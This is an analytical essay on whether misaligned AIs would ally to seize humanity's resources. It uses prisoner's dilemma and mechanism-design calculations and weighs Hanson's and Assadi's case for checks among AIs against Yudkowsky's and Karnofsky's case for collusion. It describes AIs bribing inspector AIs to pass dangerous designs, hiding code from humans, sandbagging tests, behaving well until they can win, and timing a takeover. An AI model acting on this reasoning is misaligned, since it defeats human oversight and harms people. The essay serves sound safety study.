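# Would AI systems cooperate to divide humanity's resources, and could incentives stop them?

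## The question and the game theory it needs

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly studied whether a single system pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether they can correct it when it does not. A smaller literature studies how several systems interact. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future "multipolar" if several superintelligent AIs shape it and "unipolar" if a single one does. In a multipolar future, powerful AIs whose goals differ from humans' and from each other's might block one another, or they might combine against humans. Some writers expect such AIs to hold each other in check, as rival firms do, while the online essay *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* predicts that they would ally and exclude humanity.

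The answer matters well before any AI could seize resources, because some safety methods already use one AI to check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that adversarial training (in which one system searches for another's failures) and scalable oversight (in which AIs help to supervise other AIs) both rely on the systems not cooperating.

Disputes about the problem often conflate three questions: whether AIs would want to combine, whether they could make an agreement to combine hold, and whether humans can use incentives to prevent it. These questions can have different answers. Two AIs might each prefer a joint seizure of human resources to every other available option and still never attempt it, because neither can rely on the other. Or they might be able to make perfectly binding agreements but have no reason to combine, because humans offer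 each of them a better deal.

### Misaligned AIs and what they want

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls an AI misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A narrower definition is enough for the question of coalitions, namely that a misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

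Such goals can arise in at least two ways. The first is goal misspecification, in which developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

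In both cases the resulting goal depends on accidents of training, which is one reason to expect that two misaligned AIs would want different things. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that if training in effect picks a goal at random from the many compatible with good performance, two AIs will seldom end up with the same one. The essay also guesses that most of what AIs might value would be unrelated to human values, and only rarely their direct opposite. If that is right, humans and misaligned AIs would be in conflict mainly over resources, which can be divided.

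Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer two ways to justify talk of what an AI "wants". On the literal reading, an AI's preferences are whatever its training has led it to optimise for, even if nobody can say what that is. On the other reading, which economists call revealed preference, "preferences" is shorthand for a stable pattern of choice. If a system chooses coherently, an observer can describe it as if it maximised some quantity, without settling what goes on inside it. Similarly, they remark, an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how the human brain produces choices. The second reading is safer, but it covers only systems whose choices are coherent. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push AIs towards coherence, and much of the theory's usefulness depends on that forecast.

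### Coalitions and collusion

A coalition is a group of agents that act together and share what they gain. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion, in general, as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines it as undesired cooperative behaviour. Whether cooperation counts as collusion therefore depends on whom the agents ought to be serving. Two AIs that finish a program together for their user are cooperating, but they would be colluding if they agreed to hide a flaw in it from that user.

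The scope for a coalition depends on how far the agents' goals conflict. In a common-interest game, all players want the same outcome. In a constant-sum game between two players, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they have no reason to make a pact. Hammond and colleagues place virtually all real interactions between these extremes, in what they call mixed-motive settings, where players can gain by cooperating but some of their interests still conflict.

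Unlike the chess players, AIs that compete for the same resources can both gain by cooperating if a third party also has a claim. Suppose two AIs and humanity have claims on a fixed stock of 100 units. The total never changes, so the three-way game is constant-sum, but any two of the parties can do better by joining against the third. The AIs could therefore ally even if their goals conflict, but either could also ally with humanity instead. Redwood Research considers an early misaligned AI that is too weak to take over alone and can team up with either the humans or a more powerful AI that comes later, and describes this as "kind of a coalitional game".

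### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of agents who fail to cooperate even though they would gain from it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a prosecutor who holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

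The table below shows how good each outcome of the game is for each player. The first number in each cell is for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better in either case (in game theory, it "strictly dominates"), so two players who each do the best for themselves get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order produce the same result.

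Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. When both players defect, each gets 1, and a player who switches to cooperation alone drops to 0. The definition covers only changes by one player. If both switched to cooperation together, each would get 3. A rule that makes good behaviour a Nash equilibrium among AIs may therefore still fail if the AIs can change course as a group.

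The words "cooperate" and "defect" can mislead because they sound like moral judgments. To cooperate is to stand by the other player, whatever the two are doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prisoners cooperate by colluding against the prosecutor, who hopes they will defect. Humans facing two conspiring AIs are in the prosecutor's position, so they too want the players to defect.

Both prisoners want a pact to stay silent, but being able to talk would not make it hold, contrary to what people often suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains why. A prisoner who believes the other's promise can go free by confessing, and one who doubts it still does best to confess. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk, because nothing enforces them. Letting one prisoner move first, in full view of the other, does not help either. The second would confess whatever the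 first had done, so the first, who can foresee this, confesses too.

The result can change in a repeated game, where the same players meet again and can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Nash, who commented on a draft of their study, drew a distinction that is still central to the subject. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, since doing so can't earn a reward in the last one, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. The argument fails if any round may be followed by another, because it has to start from a known last round.

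Nash also described a strategy now known as "grim": cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another. Two grim players who keep cooperating each get 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14. The prospect of future rounds can therefore sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. It is also unclear how closely an attempt to seize humanity's resources resembles one round of a long series, since a successful attempt would presumably happen only once.

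### Mechanism design

Game theorists usually take the rules as given and work out what the players will do. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce a wanted outcome. The prosecutor's offer is a small example. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel economics prize for founding the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), which awarded the prize, emphasised that designing such rules is hard because information about preferences and production possibilities is spread among many people, each of whom may use it for private ends. Economists have applied the theory to trading arrangements, regulation and voting procedures.

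AI agents add further difficulties. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, the designer doesn't know what the agents want, what they can do, or what they know about the world. The agents also take actions, while bidders in a textbook auction only report a value. An AI can underperform in tests to pass for a less capable one, but it can't pass for a more capable one. Preventing such agents from colluding is an open problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as one unsolved question how to design mechanisms that stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them.

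### A worked example

A simple case shows what an incentive against collusion has to achieve. Humans hold 100 units of resources, which two misaligned AIs, A and B, can seize only by acting together. Their attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, in which case each takes 50 units. If it fails, they get nothing, so each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40 units from the attempt. Either AI can instead inform the humans, which stops the attempt, and the humans then pay the informer an amount w.

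Suppose A is risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average payoff, and is certain that B will go through with the plan. Joining is worth 40 to A and informing is worth w, so A informs only if w exceeds 40.

That is a high price for one report, but humans should be glad to pay it. If they do nothing, they have a 20% chance of keeping their 100 units, for an expected value of 20. If they pay an informer 41, they keep 59. Any w between 40 and 80 leaves both the humans and the informer better off than the seizure would. The difficulty lies in the assumptions behind these numbers.

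The example so far assumes that A trusts B. Suppose instead that A thinks B will stick to the plan only with probability q and will otherwise inform, and that the humans pay every informer in full. Joining is then worth 40q to A, so at q = 0.5 any payment above 20 is enough to make A inform. The less A trusts B, the less the humans have to pay. A payment below 40 also leaves two Nash equilibria, one where both AIs join and one where both inform, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. If the humans instead have a single payment w to divide between two informers, any w between 40 and 80 turns the example into a prisoner's dilemma. With w = 60, a lone informer gets 60, two conspirators expect 40 each, two informers get 30 each, and a conspirator whose partner informs gets nothing.

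The threshold also depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose each further unit matters less to an AI than the one before, so that x units are worth √x to it. This AI values a guaranteed 32 units as much as the gamble on 50, so it informs if offered more than 32. An AI that values x units at x² favors risk and needs almost 45. Redwood Research suggests that a misaligned AI could be easy to satisfy if, for example, it had a modest notion of its own well-being or a goal that did not grow with the amount of matter available. The essay concedes that humans might have to offer a substantial fraction of control over the future to a powerful AI that always wants more.

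The offer's appeal also depends on whether A trusts humans to pay. If A believes they will pay with probability c, it needs the promised reward w to exceed 40/c. At c = 0.5, w must exceed 80, which is the most humans could pay without regretting it. At c = 0.4, w must exceed 100, so humans would have to promise more than they own. Raising the offer can also backfire, because an implausibly high offer may be less credible than a moderate one, as Redwood Research notes. Redwood Research regards humans' difficulty in making credible commitments as the central bottleneck for deals of this kind.

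The example also assumes that the AIs lose nothing if their attempt fails, although humans who defeat a seizure would be unlikely to leave them running as before. If each AI loses L units when the attempt fails, joining is worth 40 − 0.2L, so a loss of 50 lowers the reward needed to recruit an informer to 30. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) instead models a single AI deciding whether to confront humans. It assumes that a takeover never fails and that the AI loses only a fixed amount C for the resources and damage involved. Applied to the two AIs here, these assumptions make joining worth 50 − C, and if C is small, threatening punishment after failure would have no effect on them.

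## The argument that competing AIs would check one another

The example of two AIs and 100 units leaves out other AIs, courts, customers and anything that happens after the seizure. Some economists think these omissions matter more than the numbers. In their view, an AI considering whether to join a seizure would face many other AIs that stand to lose from it, and would have to keep dealing with them afterwards.

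The economist Robin Hanson has defended this view since at least 2009. His fullest statement is Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), where the case rests on five claims:

1. Many organisations supply many AIs, and the best AI in each field has rivals of similar ability.
2. Law and competition push suppliers to make AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. Makers and customers therefore roughly choose the values that an AI's behaviour reveals.
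3. When an AI misbehaves, its maker and customers mostly pay for it, so they have good reason to test and monitor it.
4. An AI that goes wrong anyway can do only limited harm, because rival AIs, firms and governments stand in its way.
5. A coalition strong enough to overpower all of these would be hard to assemble, and its members would have to fear becoming the next victims.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that competition would limit the harm AIs could do. He says people mostly hurt each other through roles such as employer, landlord or soldier, and that competition limits the damage in each. A tenant can move, for example, and an army faces other armies. AIs that took over these roles would have AI rivals, and humans would have AI advisers. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped collecting passengers, the taxi firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran an army and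 stopped obeying the government would be more serious, but Hanson compares this to a coup, a danger he thinks societies already know how to manage. He sees little reason to worry about other people losing control of their firms, provided they carry enough liability insurance.

This reasoning assumes that failures happen independently. A tenant gains nothing by moving if all the landlords have formed a cartel, and insurance against one rogue AI is worth little if AIs in many firms go rogue together. Hanson calls it quite implausible that advanced AIs would all merge into one system to defeat these checks. His case against coalitions therefore depends on the last claim, that they are hard to form and frightening to join.

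In his Quillette essay, Hanson doesn't rule out a "grabby" revolution, in which a coalition of AIs and their allies takes other people's assets and most humans die. He says any group that briefly commands a majority of force might try something similar. For example, working adults today could kill all the retirees and take their savings. According to Hanson, economists give legal punishment and social disapproval more weight in preventing this than compassion, which many people would credit. Those who start a revolution should also fear making later revolutions against themselves easier. If he is right, the same fear could deter AIs that have no compassion.

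Hanson's earlier *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and protection from theft, and care much less about the inhabitants' values. He argues that humans could prosper among such robots if the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, and the robots might instead keep one law for each other and another for humans.

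Hanson also appeals to the economics of agency, which studies how people get useful work out of agents they cannot fully observe. He notes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses to those who employ them are still only modest. Greater intelligence alone is therefore no reason to expect disaster. But he also lists agents' ability to coordinate with each other among the things that make them harder to manage. If more capable AIs also coordinate more easily, this research is less reassuring about coalitions than about single agents.

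Other economists have endorsed the view more often than they have developed it. *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Hanson's forecast of lawful capitalism and praises the essay as "common sense throughout", but adds no argument.

### Self-interest and dispersed power

Another version of the argument extends Adam Smith's remark that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. Few employees serve their firm's customers purely because they want to. They do it because managers pay them and rivals would otherwise take the business. By the same logic, a firm made up of misaligned AIs could serve its customers better than any of those AIs would by choice. If a cat-food company abandoned its business to try to conquer the world, competitors would take its customers, and police and soldiers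 who specialise in stopping coups would intervene. A rogue AI firm would likewise face opposition from every other AI firm and from governments with their own AIs.

Adam Smith's mechanism works because diners can tell whether their dinner is good. Once AIs do work that humans can't judge, paying for results may reward work that only looks good. Defenders of the argument reply that humans could hire AI advisers and choose them by their track records, since most claims can be checked eventually. But some claims take years to check. Two advisers might agree on everything that humans can verify within three months and disagree about the consequences five years on. The analogy also assumes that the butcher and the baker have separate interests, which copies of a single AI model might not have. And markets serve only people with something to spend, so they offer no protection to humans who have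 already lost their property.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argues for dispersing AI. He contrasts a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" future, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AIs. He expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world but still prefers it, because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas fears of runaway AI rest largely on thought experiments. His argument is about how to distribute power among people, and billions of people with AIs can check one another only if each AI acts for its user. Naam doesn't discuss AIs that collude with each other instead.

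The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* extends the idea to the AIs themselves, predicting that a variety of them would recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the book, raises the possibility that AIs could restrain each other in this way and still act as an unchecked government over humans. The constitution illustrates the danger, since its checks and balances operated for more than seventy years while slavery remained legal.

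### Secure property as a shared interest

A check among AIs protects humans only if the AIs have some reason to include humans in it. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, proposes a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because each expects the others to follow it. AIs that own things and trade with one another would depend on that rule too. If a coalition of them expropriated humans, every AI would learn that the rule has exceptions, and none could be sure it wouldn't be expropriated next. Even an AI that kept all its property would find less to buy, because other AIs would work and invest less.

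Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi grants that they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that taking everything would destroy trust that anyone's property is safe. This explanation doesn't require the owners to be strong or productive. Even if humans lived entirely off their investments, robbing them would still weaken trust in property rights.

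Guive Assadi offers "War Communism" as historical evidence. Under this policy, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was wrecking the country in the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the collapse expropriation caused. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people running the farms and factories, whereas AIs would be taking it from people who, by assumption, no longer produced anything.

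Filan argues that property rights are useful because they get productive agents to work and invest, so AIs might conclude that they can rob idle owners and leave useful ones alone. Assadi answers that most AIs would expect to become idle owners themselves. If weak, middling and strong AIs divide the work, newer models will eventually make the weak ones obsolete, leaving them with savings and no job, like the humans. A rule that idle owners forfeit everything would therefore threaten those AIs too.

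Some AIs might be confident that they will never become obsolete. Assadi and Filan imagine such AIs doing 60% of all work and weaker AIs doing the rest. If the stronger group robbed the humans, Assadi suggests, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. Filan points out that the stronger AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, though neither claims to know how hard that will be.

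### What a precedent would cost the AIs

Assadi applies the logic of repeated games even to a one-time seizure, because the AIs would keep dealing with one another afterwards. They stand to lose security in those later dealings.

Return to the two AIs that each expect 40 units from the attempt. Suppose that the attempt, whether or not it succeeds, makes property less secure, and that this costs each AI s units in every later period. Let d be the discount factor, meaning that a unit received one period from now is worth d units today. The future losses are then worth sd + sd² + sd³ and so on, which adds up to sd/(1 − d). The attempt isn't worth making if this sum is at least 40, that is, if

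s ≥ 40(1 − d)/d.

Patient AIs are easy to deter. A loss of about 4.4 units per period is enough when d = 0.9, and 0.4 units is enough when d = 0.99. An AI that expects its makers to replace it soon expects to bear the loss for fewer periods, so at d = 0.5 the loss would have to be 40 units per period.

A smaller loss would deter the AIs if the seizure required more of them. With twenty AIs instead of two, each would expect only 4 units, and at d = 0.9 a loss of about 0.44 per period would deter it. This supports Hanson's emphasis on a world with many AIs of similar strength, where no small group could win.

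The argument is weakest at s, because an AI loses security only if other AIs treat the seizure as a precedent for robbing one another. Suppose the AI would lose 10 units per period if they did, and it puts the probability of this at p. At d = 0.9, the possible loss deters the AI only if p is at least about 0.44. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is 1 unit per period, worth 9 in total, so the AI does better to take the 40. Assadi's argument therefore depends on how far AIs would see robbing humans as a threat to themselves.

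### Three rules that could replace the present one

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can easily switch to a rule that protects them but not humans. He considers three such rules.

In the first case, only a single superintelligence has property. If one AI could do everything it needed by itself, it would have no trading partners to alarm and no reason to preserve the economy. Assadi replies that no AI is likely to get that far ahead. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the acceleration dies out if r is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that r has recently been above 1. But the estimates of r come from years in which computing power and data were also growing, and the supply of chips would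 be fixed during a sudden software explosion. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%.

The second rule would protect only those AIs that coordinate with superhuman skill. Property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so agents without such problems wouldn't need them. Assadi doubts that AIs would ever be free of these problems, since even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when they hold private information or can't bind themselves. He also denies that a gap in sophistication normally leads to robbery. A man selling ice cream on a beach may know nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Following the researcher Katja Grace, he says that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can.

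Filan is less sure, because people kill pigs even though pigs give every sign of not wanting to die. Assadi responds that animals never belonged to a system of mutual restraint, whereas humans would already share one with the AIs. Filan also thinks it would be an odd coincidence if humans had already made every possible leap in coordination comparable to language. Assadi's best reply is that some AIs would probably miss the next leap and would then have the same reason as humans to fear the new rule.

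The third rule would protect AIs just because they are AIs. Assadi notes that most ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and that coalitions might just as well mix humans and AIs or set some AIs against others. This is the weakest part of his case, because it shows that AIs could divide along other lines but gives little reason to think they would overlook the most obvious division, between humans and AIs.

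Grace came to take Hanson's trust in law more seriously. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, she explains why an obvious line between two groups is dangerous. Each potential looter can expect the others on its side to join in, so nobody has to risk recruiting them. The looting also sets a weaker precedent, because if no other boundary in society is as sharp, the looters can treat the case as special and stop there. In the calculation above, a sharp line between humans and AIs would make p small. Grace therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations that blur the line, and warns against giving humans and AIs different laws from the start. Assadi wants AIs to have legal rights for a similar reason.

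### Who would enforce the rule

Laws protect people only as long as someone is able and willing to enforce them, and humans may eventually be too weak to do it themselves. Grace argues that the law could still protect powerless humans if enough powerful AIs upheld it. She treats law as a very large group's promise to side with whoever is being dominated in a smaller conflict. Plotters who want the group to abandon that promise have to win over members who hold most of its power before anyone reports them, and the larger the plot becomes, the more likely someone is to notice.

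Competing AIs could not check one another if one agent were stronger than all the others combined. Grace adds that three agents who jointly held half of all power could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could. The strength of this check therefore depends a good deal on how many companies control the leading AIs and how many distinct models they run.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic. He argues that owners of capital have historically depended on other people's work, and that democratic and egalitarian institutions were built partly on that dependence. Once AI and robots supply production and military power, he argues, the elite has no incentive to maintain those institutions. His argument is about human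 elites, but it applies at least as well to AIs that don't need human workers. It also contradicts Assadi, who thinks owners can stay secure after they stop being useful. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy. If he is right, governments would have to work to preserve the "many suppliers" in Hanson's first claim.

### The colonial analogy

European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided Africa between them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African delegates present. An African king who had trusted European rivalry, or European respect for property, to protect his kingdom would have been badly mistaken. Filan makes a related argument to Assadi, which he associates with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, that technologically advanced societies have sometimes killed weaker peoples and taken what they had.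 The division of Africa is also a problem for Assadi because taking African land didn't make Europeans noticeably less secure in their own property. They limited whose property was protected, and that limit held well enough for their purposes.

Hanson has objected to comparisons between AIs and colonisers because humans build the AIs, and each AI starts out serving particular people within human society, whereas colonisers came from outside. Supporters of the analogy answer with a fictional island, Atlantis, that hires Europeans as servants, craftsmen and managers from 1500 onwards. The islanders use European tools but never learn how they work, just as humans may be unable to follow what advanced AIs do. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run the entire economy. It is hard to believe that the islanders would still be in charge, even though they wrote the original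 contracts. An invented story can't establish what would happen, but it shows that starting out as the employer doesn't guarantee staying in control.

Assadi himself replies that conquerors rarely took everything. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. He recounts that after the Mongols conquered China, the official Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the population instead of killing it and turning the country into pasture. In these examples, however, the conquered were useful to the conquerors, as taxpayers or as local rulers who made the place easier to govern. Humans who produced nothing would have less to offer AI systems.

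He also argues that the harshest seizures were often irrational. Andrew Jackson broke treaties with Native American tribes and expelled the Cherokees, which gave other tribes good reason to fight rather than negotiate. Thomas Jefferson had earlier wanted the tribes to adopt intensive farming and then give up most of their land in partly coerced sales. Assadi tells Filan that this plan was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just, and estimates that the tribes would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. By that ratio, the rational policy toward humanity would take 90 of its 100 units.

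Filan also worries about chain reactions. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5% chance of starting an expropriation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Once one had started, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system.

He thinks Tasmania, where British settlers killed much of the Aboriginal population and removed the survivors to a penal colony, is the case that best fits the pessimists' view. In his account, this happened because the gap in technology was enormous, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. He infers that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs appeared suddenly, and in less danger if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organisations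 that also included humans.

### The assumption of gradual progress

Hanson and Assadi both rely on AI developing gradually. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that innovation has nearly always come in small steps spread across many firms, so a single AI that suddenly overwhelmed everyone else would break with all experience. He once wrote that this scenario still seemed to be the main reason for society to worry about AI. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* quotes that remark and responds with other reasons.

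The gradual change Hanson describes could still be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a forecast in which he expects the world economy to go through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries. After that, it may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. That may be true, but the institutions in his argument would have to keep working after the transition. If the economy doubled every three months, a law that took three years to pass would take effect in an economy about 4,000 times larger than when drafting began.

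Assadi expects AIs to work alongside humans for a long time because AIs' abilities are so uneven. Around the start of 2026, he observed that models which beat most professionals at competitive programming still couldn't fully replace junior developers. That gap has since narrowed. When Filan asks about twenty AIs that all advance very quickly, Assadi says this would be worse than slow progress but better than a single AI racing ahead. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of his estimate comes from the possibility that one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy. His argument would not hold in that case, because such a power would not depend on anyone else's property being secure.

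## The argument that misaligned AIs would side together against humans

Hanson and Assadi consider what an AI would lose by helping to seize human property, while their opponents consider what it would gain and doubt that humans could do much to make it refuse.

### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the natural and obvious equilibrium is for the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

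His conclusion assumes that the AIs are together strong enough to take what humans have, that each would get more by joining in than it can expect while humans remain in charge, and that the AIs notice this and find some way to rely on one another. It also assumes that humans can't take part in the agreement, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't tell whether it will keep its word.

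Yudkowsky argues against relying on incentives that make each AI do best by betraying the rest. In his view, the AIs would be much cleverer than whoever set the incentives, so if all twenty would do better by avoiding mutual betrayal, we should expect them to find a way to avoid it, perhaps one that no human has thought of. In the same way, we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a novice without predicting the moves.

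But cleverness isn't always enough for cooperation. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma already understand that they would both do better by staying silent, yet they have no way to make a binding promise. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires that AIs be able to make binding promises to each other. He believes that sufficiently advanced AIs could, because they could reason about each other's code.

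Yudkowsky gives an example in which humans use one AI to check another. The first AI designs molecular machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The second inspects the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that lets a dangerous design through, without needing to know what the inspector wants. If the inspector can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting it. For readers who doubt that such commitments are possible, he adds a simpler version. The designer hides in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs. The inspector can read this code, but humans can't.

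In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, argues that this argument conflates two claims and fails if either is false. The first is that AIs will cooperate, and the second is that training can't turn them into useful checks on each other anyway. He says realistic proposals mostly don't rely on the incentives of an inspector, an AI that checks other AIs' work. Developers can use gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score, to search for an inspector that raises compelling objections to that work. An inspector that didn't report flaws would score badly, and training would change it.

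Christiano's reply works best for flaws that humans can confirm once an inspector points them out, and less well if the inspector can tell tests from real inspections. The paperclip AI could then report every flaw in training and keep quiet only about the design that gives it half the universe.

### The case without exotic decision theory

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such AIs could ally without agreements that rest on reading each other's code, which many people doubt but the essay considers plausible. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the same population together, and ruthless executives unite against outsiders. According to the essay, they do this because the powerful negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak, not because they are loyal. Each round gives them another chance to protect their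 own interests, so the terms increasingly favour them over anyone excluded from the negotiations.

The example of two AIs and 100 units shows how this could happen. Suppose humans offer A 41 units to inform on B, slightly more than the 40 it expects from the seizure. Before A next speaks to the humans, it exchanges a thousand messages with B. A hints at the offer to win a concession, and B raises A's share from 50 units to 55. A now expects 0.8 × 55 = 44 units from the seizure, so the humans' offer of 41 is no longer enough.

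The humans can also raise their bid. In principle either side could offer almost 80, since B gains from any share above zero and the humans gain from any payment below 80. When the limits are equal, B has the advantage because it can respond faster. However, A takes a risk by mentioning the offer, because B then knows that humans pay informers and could go to them first.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related point about property in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It imagines two AIs agreeing to respect each other's property but not humans', the kind of rule that Assadi hoped AIs would not adopt. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer will rob the neighbours, so the AIs could rob humans without losing each other's trust.

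### The last chance to seize power

Some researchers want to use misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, while other AIs watch for sabotage. Another page of the supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, compares this plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children own a chest of treasure and reward anyone who reports a plot. The rewards work until the sociopaths can take the chest.

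Asking the AIs to solve alignment gives them more reason to collude, because success would permanently end their chances of taking humanity's resources. In the analogy, the children offer the sociopaths a pittance to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths' reason to look for a way to collude is strongest just before they finish the ritual.

Suppose an AI expects 40 units from joining a seizure of resources now. If it works honestly for a year instead, it receives 10 units and thinks there is a 90% chance that it could join the same seizure next year. Waiting is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 units, which is better than acting now. In the last year before humans have an aligned superintelligence, the AI has no later chance to wait for, so honest work is worth only 10 units. The reward that kept it working in earlier years would then no longer be enough,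 even though this is when humans would most need it to be.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AIs can tell when the last chance has come, which may be hard if each sees only part of the project. The second is that humans would offer them only a pittance. But humans with an aligned superintelligence would have far more to give away than they have now, and could promise the AIs a share of it, though this would work only if the AIs believed the promise.

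### Karnofsky's reply to the balance of power

If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, each might prevent the others from bringing down civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses this objection in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) and thinks it is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new military technology. But he argues that if the AIs' goals differ from humans' and the AIs are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the number and resources of all AIs compared with those of all humans, not on how many owners the AIs have.

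Karnofsky estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI its developer could run. If training the AI takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing used for training could run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, compared with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky expects them to behave well until they see a real chance of winning, just as a discontented population avoids hopeless uprisings.

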